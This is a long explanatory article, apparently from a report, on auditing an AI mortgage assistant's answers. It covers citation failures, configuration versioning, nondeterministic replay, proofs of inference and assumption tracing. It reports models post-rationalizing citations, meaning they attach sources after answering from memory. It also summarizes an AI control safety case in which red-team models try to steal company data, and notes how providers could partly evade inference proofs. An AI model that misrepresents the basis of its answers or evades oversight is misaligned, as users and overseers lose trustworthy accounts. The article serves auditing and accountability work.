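| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The two research agents failed for different reasons. Most of the Gemini agent's failed addresses had probably never existed, while about two thirds of the OpenAI agent's had once worked. An out-of-date search index could explain the OpenAI agent's failures, but not addresses that never existed.

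Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses lower bounds, which seems too strong, because a real page that went offline before the archive saved it would also count as invented. Newer models have replaced all of these systems, so current rates may be very different.

Failure rates also varied by subject. In a second set of 168,021 addresses, 4.0% of the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited for mathematics questions failed, compared with 17.4% for health care and medicine. Answers with more links weren't more reliable. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 11, but GPT-5.1's links failed twice as often.

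Dead and invented links are fairly easy to fix because software can detect them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because the sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool also can't check whether a working page is relevant to the claim.

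Someone has to read both a claim and its source to find out whether the source supports it. *ReportBench* (2025), a test in which research agents write academic surveys, found that many models' statements often matched their cited sources poorly. In a manual check, its researchers found an OpenAI agent misreporting a real source and a Gemini model citing a web address that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues describe the first kind of error as DERIVE without SUPPORT, meaning that the claim came from the source but the source doesn't justify it. This can be harder to catch than an invented link, because the source is real and on the right subject.

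Citations can also be accurate but attached to the wrong part of an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer would score well on a count of correct citations because it cites sources for "novel" and for the title, but it cites none for "three months", the only fact the question asked for.

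### Sources added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model already has an answer and then looks for a document that seems to support it. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory and then cite a document that states this. The citation would be correct but unfaithful. If the model instead cited a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation would also be wrong. In an experiment, they found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

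In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model and a better control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question and five passages, and told it to end each sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences onto the end of a passage that sentence hadn't cited, and asked again with the originally cited passage still available.

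In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

To measure the effect of the added words, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

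effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added).

The effect was 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percentage points on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 points on a set based on other web text. Subtracting the control rate matters a great deal in some versions of the test. When the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time, compared with 100% without the added words. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 57% isn't directly comparable with the newer figures.

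Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers, and in one case useful search steps, but never accurate citations. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of about seven points. One agent was 3.0 points worse than the original model on the web text.

We can't tell from these figures what share of ordinary citations a model adds afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model may cite the altered passage just because it was told to answer from the passages and that one now contains the words. The test could also miss cases, because a model that already knew the answer might attach the right passage both times, and its citation would look faithful.

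A source added afterwards may do no harm at first. If the assistant took the 35% figure from its training and then attached the March policy, the customer got the right cap and a page that confirmed it. When the policy changes to 30% in July, an assistant that takes the figure from the page would switch to 30%, while one that relies on its training might keep using 35% and cite a page that contradicts it.

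### Terms that change meaning

References inside the reasoning can drift as well, even when every outside source is stable. Suppose the customer earns 4,000 a month before tax and takes home 3,000. In July, after the cap has fallen to 30%, she asks about the same loan again and the assistant reasons as follows:

1. The bank allows payments of up to 30% of income.
2. The customer's income is 4,000.
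3. 30% of 4,000 is 1,200, and 954.83 is below 1,200.
4. Therefore the loan passes.

The policy supports line 1 if "income" means net income, and a payslip supports line 2 if "income" means gross income. No single meaning makes both lines true. With net income throughout, the limit is 900 and the loan does not qualify. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. An investigator who checked each line against its source could approve all of them, because the error is the change in what "income" means from one line to the next.

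In March, when the cap was 35%, the same slip would not have changed the verdict on this loan, because the payment is below the limit on both gross income (1,400) and net income (1,050). A bank that tested only its assistant's verdicts might therefore not have found the problem until the cap changed. A reviewer can catch it by reading the reasoning with "income" replaced by its full definition wherever it appears, and checking whether each line is still true.

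### Identifiers for claims and definitions

Phrases such as "this figure" and "the limit above" are also nominal references, and it can become unclear what they refer to when someone edits or summarises the text. Even a complete sentence may depend on the text around it for its meaning. Wallat and colleagues discuss an answer that places a citation after the single word "tallest". To check the citation, a reader has to assemble the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, from the rest of the sentence.

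One remedy is to write each important claim so that it makes sense alone, and give it an identifier. For the March answer, the list might begin like this:

- **D1, version 1:** "Net income" means monthly pay after tax and other deductions.
- **C1:** The customer's net income, as defined in D1 version 1, is 3,000 a month.
- **C2:** On the day of the answer, the bank's cap on mortgage payments was 35% of net income, as defined in D1 version 1.
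- **C3:** The monthly payment on the loan is 954.83.

If a payslip later shows 2,700, the investigator can mark C1 as false, and it will be clear which figure is wrong. Each identifier has to belong to one exact wording. If someone changes C2 to say 30%, the new wording is a different claim and needs a new identifier.

Matching claims by their wording is a poor substitute for a stable reference. Khan and Bhuyan had to rely on wording to find the same claim in two versions of an answer. They chose the sentence that best matched the original and required a score of at least 0.3. The score is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number that appear in either. This was reasonable for comparing two answers to one question, but the method could also treat different claims as the same. For example, "the cap is 35%" and "the cap is 30%" share three of five distinct words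 and score 0.6.

Definitions need versions for the same reason. "Affordable" meant a payment of at most 35% of net income in March and at most 30% from June. "This loan is affordable" is true under the March definition and false under the June one, and the two verdicts don't contradict each other as long as each includes its version.

### Correcting a definition

One possible objection is that fixed definitions make mistakes permanent. Suppose the bank discovers in August that D1 should also have subtracted student-loan repayments. If its records must keep pointing to version 1, the bank may seem stuck with a definition it knows is wrong.

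The bank can instead publish version 2 with a link to version 1 and the reason for the change. New answers use version 2, while the record of the March answer still points to version 1. The investigator can then check whether the answer followed the definition in force at the time and, separately, whether the loan would have passed under the corrected one. If the bank had overwritten version 1, the investigator could check the loan only against the corrected definition.

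The reason for the change affects what happens to old answers, and a version number alone doesn't show that reason. The June cap was a new policy, so 35% remains the right figure for March. The August change corrected a definition that was already wrong in March, so the bank may need to review all the advice it gave under version 1.

Keeping old versions of a definition doesn't help anyone discover a mistake in it, and it might discourage corrections. Staff may hesitate to change a definition if they then have to decide which of several thousand old answers to reopen. But the customers who got those answers received the same advice whether or not the bank kept versions, and without versions the bank would have no reliable way to find the people affected.

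Nominal references are still useful for finding the current rule. A customer who asks about the cap in October wants the latest policy, so a link that always leads to it works well. The record of the answer she got in March also needs the saved version of the policy.

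## Identifying the system that gave the answer

The bank's log from March records the name of the model that answered, but a model's name is often a nominal reference too, so the version it refers to can change. Suppose the logged name is "assistant-large". In March the provider used that name for a snapshot (one fixed version of a model) from January, which nearly always failed to warn customers that the affordability test leaves out childcare. The March answer lacked the warning, and thousands of other customers never saw it either. In July the provider moved the name to a newer snapshot. In September the investigator sends the customer's question to "assistant-large" several times, and every answer includes the warning. The investigator therefore treats the March omission as a rare error and closes the case.

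### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour for users and isn't publicly disclosed. The switch in July would count as one if the provider didn't announce it. Many silent updates don't change the model's weights.

| What can change | Who can change it | Possible effect on the mortgage answer |
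| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, or the numerical precision at which they run | Provider | The childcare warning disappears |
| Routing, which picks a model for each request | Provider | A smaller model answers at busy times |
| Filters | Provider or bank | A filter deletes a sentence about financial risk |
| Instructions | Bank | The test uses gross income instead of net |
| Retrieval | Bank | The search finds an old policy page |
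| Tools | Bank | The calculator assumes 25 years instead of 30 |

The bank controls much of what this table lists, so its own staff can mislead its investigator. An employee who rewrites the instructions in May without keeping the old text makes the March system as hard to identify as the provider did in July.

The public release notes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek list ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. Anyone whose log contains only that name has to work out from the dates which release answered.

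One model name can also refer to different systems on the same day. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's own service doesn't have that filter. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, discloses that it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit number format. Groq hosts the same weights but doesn't disclose which number format it uses.

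### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined what outsiders can find out about seven hosts and nine companies that sell access to their own models. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety evaluations, plus four that apply only to hosts.

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
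| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin, so that it won't change silently | 5 |
| Publishes a map from general names to snapshots | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 |

OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Other companies' software reaches the model through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Despite its length, the report doesn't match the two sets of names, so an auditor can't tell which snapshot received the scores.

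The zero in the last row depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. The scoring guide's criterion is whether an outsider can connect the model in the API to a particular published evaluation. Anthropic arguably comes close, because it names a fixed snapshot that customers can call, although some of its reported scores are the highest from several internal versions. But in discussing the results, Abraham and Bucknall ask for a way to verify that the weights, instructions and filters in use match those evaluated. Better documentation alone could not meet that standard, because outsiders would still have to trust that the dated name in an API response is accurate.

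One researcher did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. The other researcher checked whether the evidence justified the scores but didn't score the providers independently, so we don't know how often two raters would disagree. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in how existing versions behave. It also ranks OpenAI (23 points) above Cohere (22), although two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere, which gives it the higher percentage.

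The scores measure public disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. A bank could ask for those records in its contract. The bank could also pin a snapshot if the provider allows it, which would have prevented the confusion in July.

Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later request the same version. The hash specifies exactly which version Replicate should run, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run it.

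### Identifying the whole configuration

A pinned snapshot fixes the weights but not the bank's instructions, search index or tools. Azarang calls the full set the "behavioral tuple": source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime settings and environment. His concern is the moment when an organisation moves a system from testing into service. He sets four conditions for justifying that move:

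- **Artifact continuity:** The software package in service is the exact one that the organisation evaluated.
- **Behavioral continuity:** The whole tuple in service is the one that it evaluated.
- **Evidence continuity:** The test results came from this tuple and not from an earlier one.
- **Authority continuity:** Someone entitled to approve this system did so, with the right scope and in the right order relative to the evidence.

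Suppose the bank tests its assistant in January and a committee approves it, but an employee rewrites the instructions just before launch. If the instructions are stored outside the software package, the package is unchanged and the first condition holds. The other three fail because the tests and the approval covered the old instructions, which the assistant never used with customers.

Some differences between testing and service are intentional, such as the environment label. Azarang therefore requires organisations to list in advance which parts must match and which may differ. Without that list, a strict comparison would flag these intentional differences at every launch.

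He also grades how strong a check stands between testing and service:

| Level | Check before the system goes into service |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None |
| 1 | An authorised person approves it, with no evidence required |
| 2 | An automated test must pass, but nothing ties the result to an exact version |
| 3 | An automated test must pass, and the result refers to a hash of what it tested |
| 4 | As level 3, and the approval refers to the same hash |

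Level 2 isn't necessarily safer than level 1, as Azarang acknowledges, because a person's approval and an automated test guard against different problems. The important step is from level 2 to level 3, the first level at which a later reader can establish what the test covered.

Azarang tried the scale on 30 public software projects, comparing the level declared in each project's setup files with the level its published records supported. Fifteen had adopted tools for attesting to their releases, and all fifteen declared level 3. Five demonstrably reached it and two reached only level 2. He couldn't determine the level of the other eight, mostly because their releases contained no built files to check. These records concern software packages rather than models and instructions, so we can't infer from them how a bank's AI assistant would score.

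For AI configurations, he instead surveyed the documentation of 47 delivery platforms, of which 20 build and release software and 27 run models or agents. He found none that records a content-addressed identity for the whole tuple by default. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms do keep numbered versions that nobody can edit afterwards, which helps investigators. But a numbered version may refer to things that can change. In Google's Vertex AI, for example, an agent's revision stores the addresses of some files rather than their contents. On Vercel, a team's routing rules can change which model answers without creating a new deployment.

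The survey is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude models for two rounds of grading, the second blind to the first. On the question about the tuple, the two rounds agreed for all 20 software platforms and for 23 of the other 27, and neither round found a platform that records such an identity by default. Similar models could still overlook the same page twice, and documentation may leave out things that a platform records. Azarang lists the pages behind each negative result, so anyone can refute the finding by producing one page that he missed. The finding may also soon be out of date, because the platforms are changing quickly. OpenAI had scheduled its versioning of this kind to shut down on 30 November 2026, while Anthropic was introducing its own.

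The bank doesn't have to wait for its platform. It could list the parts of its configuration in a file, with a hash for each, then hash the file and store that hash with every answer:

```
instructions       hash of the text
lending policy     hash of the saved file
tool definitions   hash of the text
answer filter      hash of the program
model              "assistant-large, January snapshot"
```

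If anyone at the bank changes the instructions, the file's hash changes. The last line identifies the model less reliably because the bank doesn't have the weights and can record only the model's name. If the provider changed the model but kept the name, the hash would stay the same.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Once the investigator knows the March configuration, an obvious next step is replay, which means running the system again on the same inputs, including the tool results. The investigator should give the model the saved 4%, because the rate table may contain a different figure by September.

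Even then the answer may differ. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each piece of text. At temperatures above zero it makes random choices, which a fixed starting number, or seed, can make repeatable. In practice, answers often vary even at temperature zero, although the software always takes the most probable piece.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With four digits, for example,

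(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001.

In the first sum, each 0.4 is rounded down to nothing, but in the second, the two are added first to make 0.8, which rounds up.

Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the same additions in the same order always give the same total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a graphics chip multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times, with identical results. The order varies because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the wording of a customer's answer can depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

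The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. If "Yes" and "This" were nearly tied as the first word of the mortgage answer, one run might begin "Yes, you can afford it" and another "This loan passes the bank's test, which doesn't consider childcare".

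According to a forum summary of the Thinking Machines work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard software and got 80 different responses. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to the chip type, chip count and number format also altered reasoning models' answers at temperature zero.

### What repeatable answers cost

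One remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 runs produced the same response, but the system runs more slowly because the fastest order for a small batch isn't the fastest for a large one. In tests of two Qwen models, *BlockLock* (2026) found that this approach more than doubled response times. Keeping the shape of every batch fixed instead added only 5.4–6.9% to response times.

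Software advertised as repeatable may not be fully repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) reports tests of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many companies use to run models. The tests varied the batch size, how the software divided long prompts, and whether it reused earlier calculations. Both programs sometimes gave different internal scores for the same text. A different score doesn't always change the next word, but an investigator who needs an exact match can't rule out that it did.

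Deterministic software is also of limited use to a bank that rents its model, because the provider decides whether to run that software. Even when the provider runs it, answers are repeatable only while the rest of the system stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature to zero does not keep the same snapshot in service.

### Replaying a model that varies or no longer exists

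An investigator can learn a lot from replays even if none of them exactly matches the original answer. Suppose the January snapshot is still available and the investigator runs the March inputs through it 100 times. If the childcare warning is missing from 90 of the answers, its absence in March was normal for that system, and the bank should contact other customers.

If the warning appears all 100 times, the result is harder to interpret. Let p be the chance that one answer lacks the warning. The chance of seeing no such answer in 100 runs is

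(1 − p)^100,

which is more than 5% whenever p is below about 3%. So the system might still leave out the warning in as many as 3% of its answers. For an assistant that has advised 10,000 customers, that would be 300 people.

None of this is possible after the snapshot disappears. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A bank that had used the model through Anthropic in March could have tried to replay it on Bedrock during the summer. But Bedrock's filters or precision might have differed from Anthropic's, so a different answer would have proved little. After 10 September, the bank would have had no listed alternative source for the model.

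A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep the weights and software, though it may also need the same type of chip to reproduce an answer exactly. A bank that rents access to a model can run a standard set of customer questions many times before the provider retires a snapshot, and save the answers. These wouldn't reproduce every later complaint, but they would show whether omissions like the one in March were common. The bank may have to keep its records for years after the model is gone, so it shouldn't rely on rerunning the model to fill gaps in the records.

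### Proving which model answered

So far the investigator has had to trust the provider about which model ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains why simpler remedies fall short. A signed receipt comes from the provider, which is the party under suspicion. Hardware that certifies what it ran requires the investigator to trust the chipmaker. Other methods take fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. One, *TOPLOC*, detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its developers' tests and needs only 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens (pieces of text). But the investigator needs the model's weights to check a fingerprint, and the provider of a closed model won't hand them over.

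A cryptographic proof of inference can avoid that problem. It works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a value computed from the weights that fixes them and can keep them secret.
2. For a given reply, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produce it from the given prompt.
3. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check it without having the weights.

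In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* changed that in November 2026 by presenting a system called FlashProve. Solberg's *Sable*, from the same month, describes another system with different trade-offs.

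| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion |
| Computation, compared with serving the model | About 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
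| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two cost ratios aren't directly comparable because their baselines are different systems. A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which would be too expensive for every casual chat but trivial for a disputed mortgage.

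FlashProve and Sable differ in how much of a reply they check. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most probable one after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but FlashProve doesn't check random choices. A shortened reply would still pass, so a provider could drop a warning from the end. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. But it reveals some information about the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for open models. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also warns that FlashProve's published description, computer-checked protocol and running code may not match exactly.

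Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, whose arithmetic has no rounding differences between runs. This version doesn't always choose the same words as the ordinary one. Sable's most probable token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's differed at 6.8% and 9.4% in two sets of text. The bank could therefore have gotten an exact proof of the March answer only if it had been using the integer version in March. A system like Sable would also make replay exact for as long as someone kept the weights and inputs.

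Song's design leaves the ordinary model in service and checks random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. It also commits the provider to hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words, which brings it closer to identifying a whole configuration. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass, and stricter settings use more resources. Song presents this as adequate against common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, but it offers less assurance in a dispute over one missing sentence.

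The date of the commitment also matters. If the provider had published it by March, a later proof could tie the answer to weights the provider had already fixed. If it published the commitment only after the complaint, the proof would show only that some model it held by then could produce the answer. No such proof shows that the inputs were true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs, so a reply based on a wrong interest rate could still have a valid proof.

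### What a replay can show

If a replay reproduces the March answer, the investigator knows that this configuration could have produced it. Other configurations might have produced it too, since almost any competent model can tell that 954.83 is below 1,050. Unusual wording in the answer would narrow the possibilities, and a proof checked against a commitment made in March would narrow them much further.

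Neither would explain why the answer left out the warning. To test whether the false note in the assistant's memory was the cause, the investigator has to compare replays with and without it. Suppose the warning is missing from 90 of 100 replays with the note and from 5 of 100 without it. The note clearly makes a large difference, but up to about 5 in every 90 of the omissions might have happened anyway, and the March answer could have been one of them. The replays also don't show how the model got from the note to the shorter answer, or whether a similar note about another customer would have the same effect.

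## Tracing a conclusion back to its assumptions

By September, the investigator may know exactly which system wrote the March answer but not which assumptions the answer relied on. Suppose the bank discovers that the 4% in its rate table was an introductory rate, and that this loan would really have cost 5%. The answer the customer received is now in doubt, along with every other answer that used 4%. To deal with them, the bank has to know which conclusions would have been different without that figure.

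### What makes an assumption traceable

An assumption is a statement that the reasoning uses without deriving or supporting it. It is traceable if it is stated explicitly, has its own identifier, and is linked to every conclusion that depends on it.

The calculation in the March answer assumes that the interest rate stays at 4% for all 360 payments, but the answer only includes the phrase "4% interest". Linking an assumption to every conclusion that depends on it is harder still. For example, if the assistant later told the customer how much she could spend on a car, that advice probably depended on the same rate.

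Several other kinds of statement look like assumptions, and an investigator has to treat each differently.

| Kind of statement | In the mortgage case | What the investigator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption | The rate will stay at 4% for 30 years | Works out what follows without it |
| Cited fact | The rate table gave 4% that day | Compares it with the saved table |
| Inference rule | If the payment is at or below the cap, the loan passes | Asks whether this step is legitimate for any loan |
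| Caveat | This answer is not a loan offer | Checks that the customer saw it |

The same sentence can belong in different rows. "Her net income is 3,000" is an assumption if the assistant took her word for it and a cited fact if the assistant read it from a payslip. A caveat is easier to recognise because the argument still works without it.

Not every inference rule can be listed as an assumption. Lewis Carroll explained why in 1895. If someone insists on adding each rule to the premises, they need a further rule to get from the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end. The bank's affordability test can be listed, though. Somebody chose it, so it would be sensible to record that choice as an assumption that people can dispute.

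### Truth maintenance

Programmers met this problem in the 1970s, in software that reasoned by making guesses. When such a program reached a contradiction, it undid its latest guess, then the one before, even if neither had contributed to the contradiction. In 1977 Stallman and Sussman had a program record which guesses each result depended on, so that it could go straight back to one that had contributed. Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 made this record-keeping a separate component. De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a problem solver that draws inferences and a truth maintenance system that records them. The truth maintenance system doesn't have to contain any information about the subject, such as mortgages.

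Doyle's version works roughly like this:

1. Whenever the problem solver reaches a conclusion, it passes on a justification, which lists the statements that the step used directly.
2. The system marks a conclusion as "in", meaning currently believed, if at least one of its justifications holds. Otherwise it marks the conclusion as "out".
3. When someone withdraws an assumption, the system finds each conclusion that used it and checks for another justification that still holds.
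4. If there is none, that conclusion goes out too, and the system repeats the check for whatever depended on it.

The system also has to avoid circular justifications. If "the loan passes" justified "her finances are sound" and the second justified the first, each could sustain the other even after the income figure that supported both was withdrawn. Doyle therefore required every belief to have a chain of support that doesn't include the belief itself. A justification could also depend on the absence of a statement, as in "her income is unchanged unless a payslip shows otherwise". A new payslip showing a different income would then automatically remove the default assumption.

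On the rival "coherence" view, it's reasonable to keep any belief that fits with the others, without remembering where it came from, and to change as little as possible when something turns out to be wrong. People may well work this way, since nobody remembers where most of their knowledge came from. But it's a poor way to handle a complaint, because "the loan passes" still fits with everything else in the customer's file after the bank has withdrawn the rate it was based on.

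A system like Doyle's holds one set of beliefs at a time. To compare a 4% rate with a 5% rate, someone has to withdraw one, add the other and let the system update the beliefs that depend on it. To learn which assumptions a conclusion depends on, someone has to trace back through its justifications, then through the justifications for the beliefs they rely on. De Kleer's version instead stores the assumptions with the conclusion.

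It calls a set of assumptions an environment. Each conclusion has a label, which is a list of environments that yield it. *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems*, a set of university lecture notes, gives four requirements for the label of a conclusion c:

- **Sound:** c follows from every environment in the label, together with the recorded justifications.
- **Consistent:** no environment in the label leads to a contradiction.
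- **Complete:** every consistent environment that yields c contains one of the environments in the label.
- **Minimal:** no environment in the label contains another.

To build the label for a conclusion c that follows from a and b, the system joins each environment of a with each environment of b. It then discards any combination that is contradictory or contains a smaller one. If c has several justifications, the system does this for each and merges the results.

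### Withdrawing the 4% rate

Suppose the customer mentioned in March that she expected a pay rise to 3,500, and the assistant did a second calculation with the higher income and a more cautious rate. The file then contains five assumptions: R4 and R5 for the two rates, I3000 and I3500 for the two incomes, and K35 for the cap. The loan is 200,000 over 30 years throughout.

```
{R4}           gives  payment 954.83
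{R5}           gives  payment 1,073.64
{I3000, K35}   gives  limit 1,050
{I3500, K35}   gives  limit 1,225

954.83 is below 1,050:
{R4, I3000, K35}   gives  affordable

1,073.64 is below 1,225:
{R5, I3500, K35}   gives  affordable
```

The label of "affordable", in the bank's narrow sense, consists of the last two sets. The system also records that R4 contradicts R5 and that I3000 contradicts I3500, so no environment can contain both members of either pair.

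When the bank withdraws R4, the first set of assumptions fails. Replacing R4 with a 5% rate doesn't help, because the payment would be 1,073.64, above the limit of 1,050. The second set doesn't include R4, so it still holds without any recalculation. But the advice is still wrong if the customer still takes home 3,000. The label lists the conditions under which the loan passes, and the investigator needs the customer's payslip to find out which of them she meets. If she did get the pay rise, the verdict is right, though not for the reason the assistant gave in March.

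K35 is in both sets, so withdrawing it would invalidate both. Under the 30% cap the bank adopted in June, the limits are 900 and 1,050, and neither calculation passes.

A third combination, {R4, I3500, K35}, also makes the loan pass. It isn't in the label because the assistant never compared 954.83 with 1,225, and a label includes only combinations that follow from recorded steps. Such gaps usually won't matter much, but here the missing combination is the only one of the three that would still pass under the June cap, since 954.83 is below 1,050. A clerk who used the old label as a list of cases to retest would wrongly conclude that no combination passes any more.

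Labels let the bank check the other customers' answers fairly quickly. It searches for every answer whose label includes R4, sets aside those whose label also has a set of assumptions without R4 that is true of that customer, and reviews the rest.

De Kleer's method can require a lot of computation, because n assumptions form 2^n possible sets, which is over a million for 20 assumptions. Some later versions examine the most likely sets first and may miss others. A mortgage answer has only a handful of assumptions, so the bank's difficulty would instead be getting the justifications, which a language model doesn't supply. The bank's software can record a justification when it looks up a rate or calls the calculator. But when the model takes a step in its reasoning text, a person or another program has to work out what the step used, and may get it wrong. A label also includes only assumptions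 that support the conclusion, so the false note in the assistant's memory wouldn't appear in any of the sets.

### Assurance cases

Whether the bank should let the assistant advise customers at all depends on test results, expert judgement and guesses about how customers will behave. Engineers who have to justify a railway signalling system or a nuclear plant face the same kind of question. They write an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence. They usually call it a safety case if the main claim is about safety. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these arguments, assumptions have their own symbol, so a reviewer can find them without reading the whole document.

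A small part of the bank's case might look like this:

```
CLAIM       The assistant rarely passes a loan that
            fails the bank's test
  CLAIM       It calculates payments correctly
    EVIDENCE    Results for 5,000 test loans
  CLAIM       It uses the right income
    EVIDENCE    A comparison of 200 chats with payslips
    ASSUMPTION  Customers in the sample resemble
                customers in general
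```

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious example for AI. Its main claim is that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company won't leak sensitive information. The evidence comes from a test in which a "red team" builds models that try to steal data from an imitation of the company's systems. The claim also depends on three assumptions: that the red team brought out the full extent of the models' abilities, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the test to real use. A critic who thinks the imitation was unrealistic can therefore tell which assumption to dispute.

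Withdrawing an assumption has a less definite effect here than in the mortgage calculation. If the red team turns out to have been only moderately skilled, the main claim becomes less likely, but nobody can say exactly how much less. The structure still shows which parts of the argument need redoing.

The people who write an assurance case normally want its conclusion to be true, and this can affect what they think to question. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave severely criticised the aircraft's safety case. He attributed its poor quality partly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. People who hold an assumption like that are unlikely to include it in a diagram of their argument.

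### Proofs that a computer checks

Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to making every assumption traceable. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A part called the kernel checks that each proof follows from axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof uses, including those used by earlier theorems it builds on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to read the list.

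| What is on the list | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | The proof uses standard axioms of Lean's logic |
| `sorryAx` | The proof, or one it builds on, is unfinished |
| A name containing `_native` | The proof trusts the result of a calculation by compiled code |
| Anything else | Someone added an axiom, and the theorem is only as good as that axiom |

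Even simple results can depend on all three standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of `nextOdd`, a short program that turns 4 into 5 and leaves 5 unchanged, with a proof that the result is odd.

The list corresponds to a single environment in de Kleer's sense. It contains the axioms this proof used, which may be more than the theorem needs, and it doesn't show whether another proof could use fewer. Lean also cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. Lean's documentation warns that a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything.

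An assumption can also be part of the theorem itself, and the command won't list it. For example, one user in a Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2022) discussion proved that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4. The theorem is valid because anything follows from a false statement, and Lean reported that it used no axioms. Similarly, a formal version of the March answer might begin "if her net income is 3,000 and the cap is 35%", and the list of axioms would contain neither figure. A reader who wants all the assumptions has to read both the list and the theorem.

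### Reading the statement

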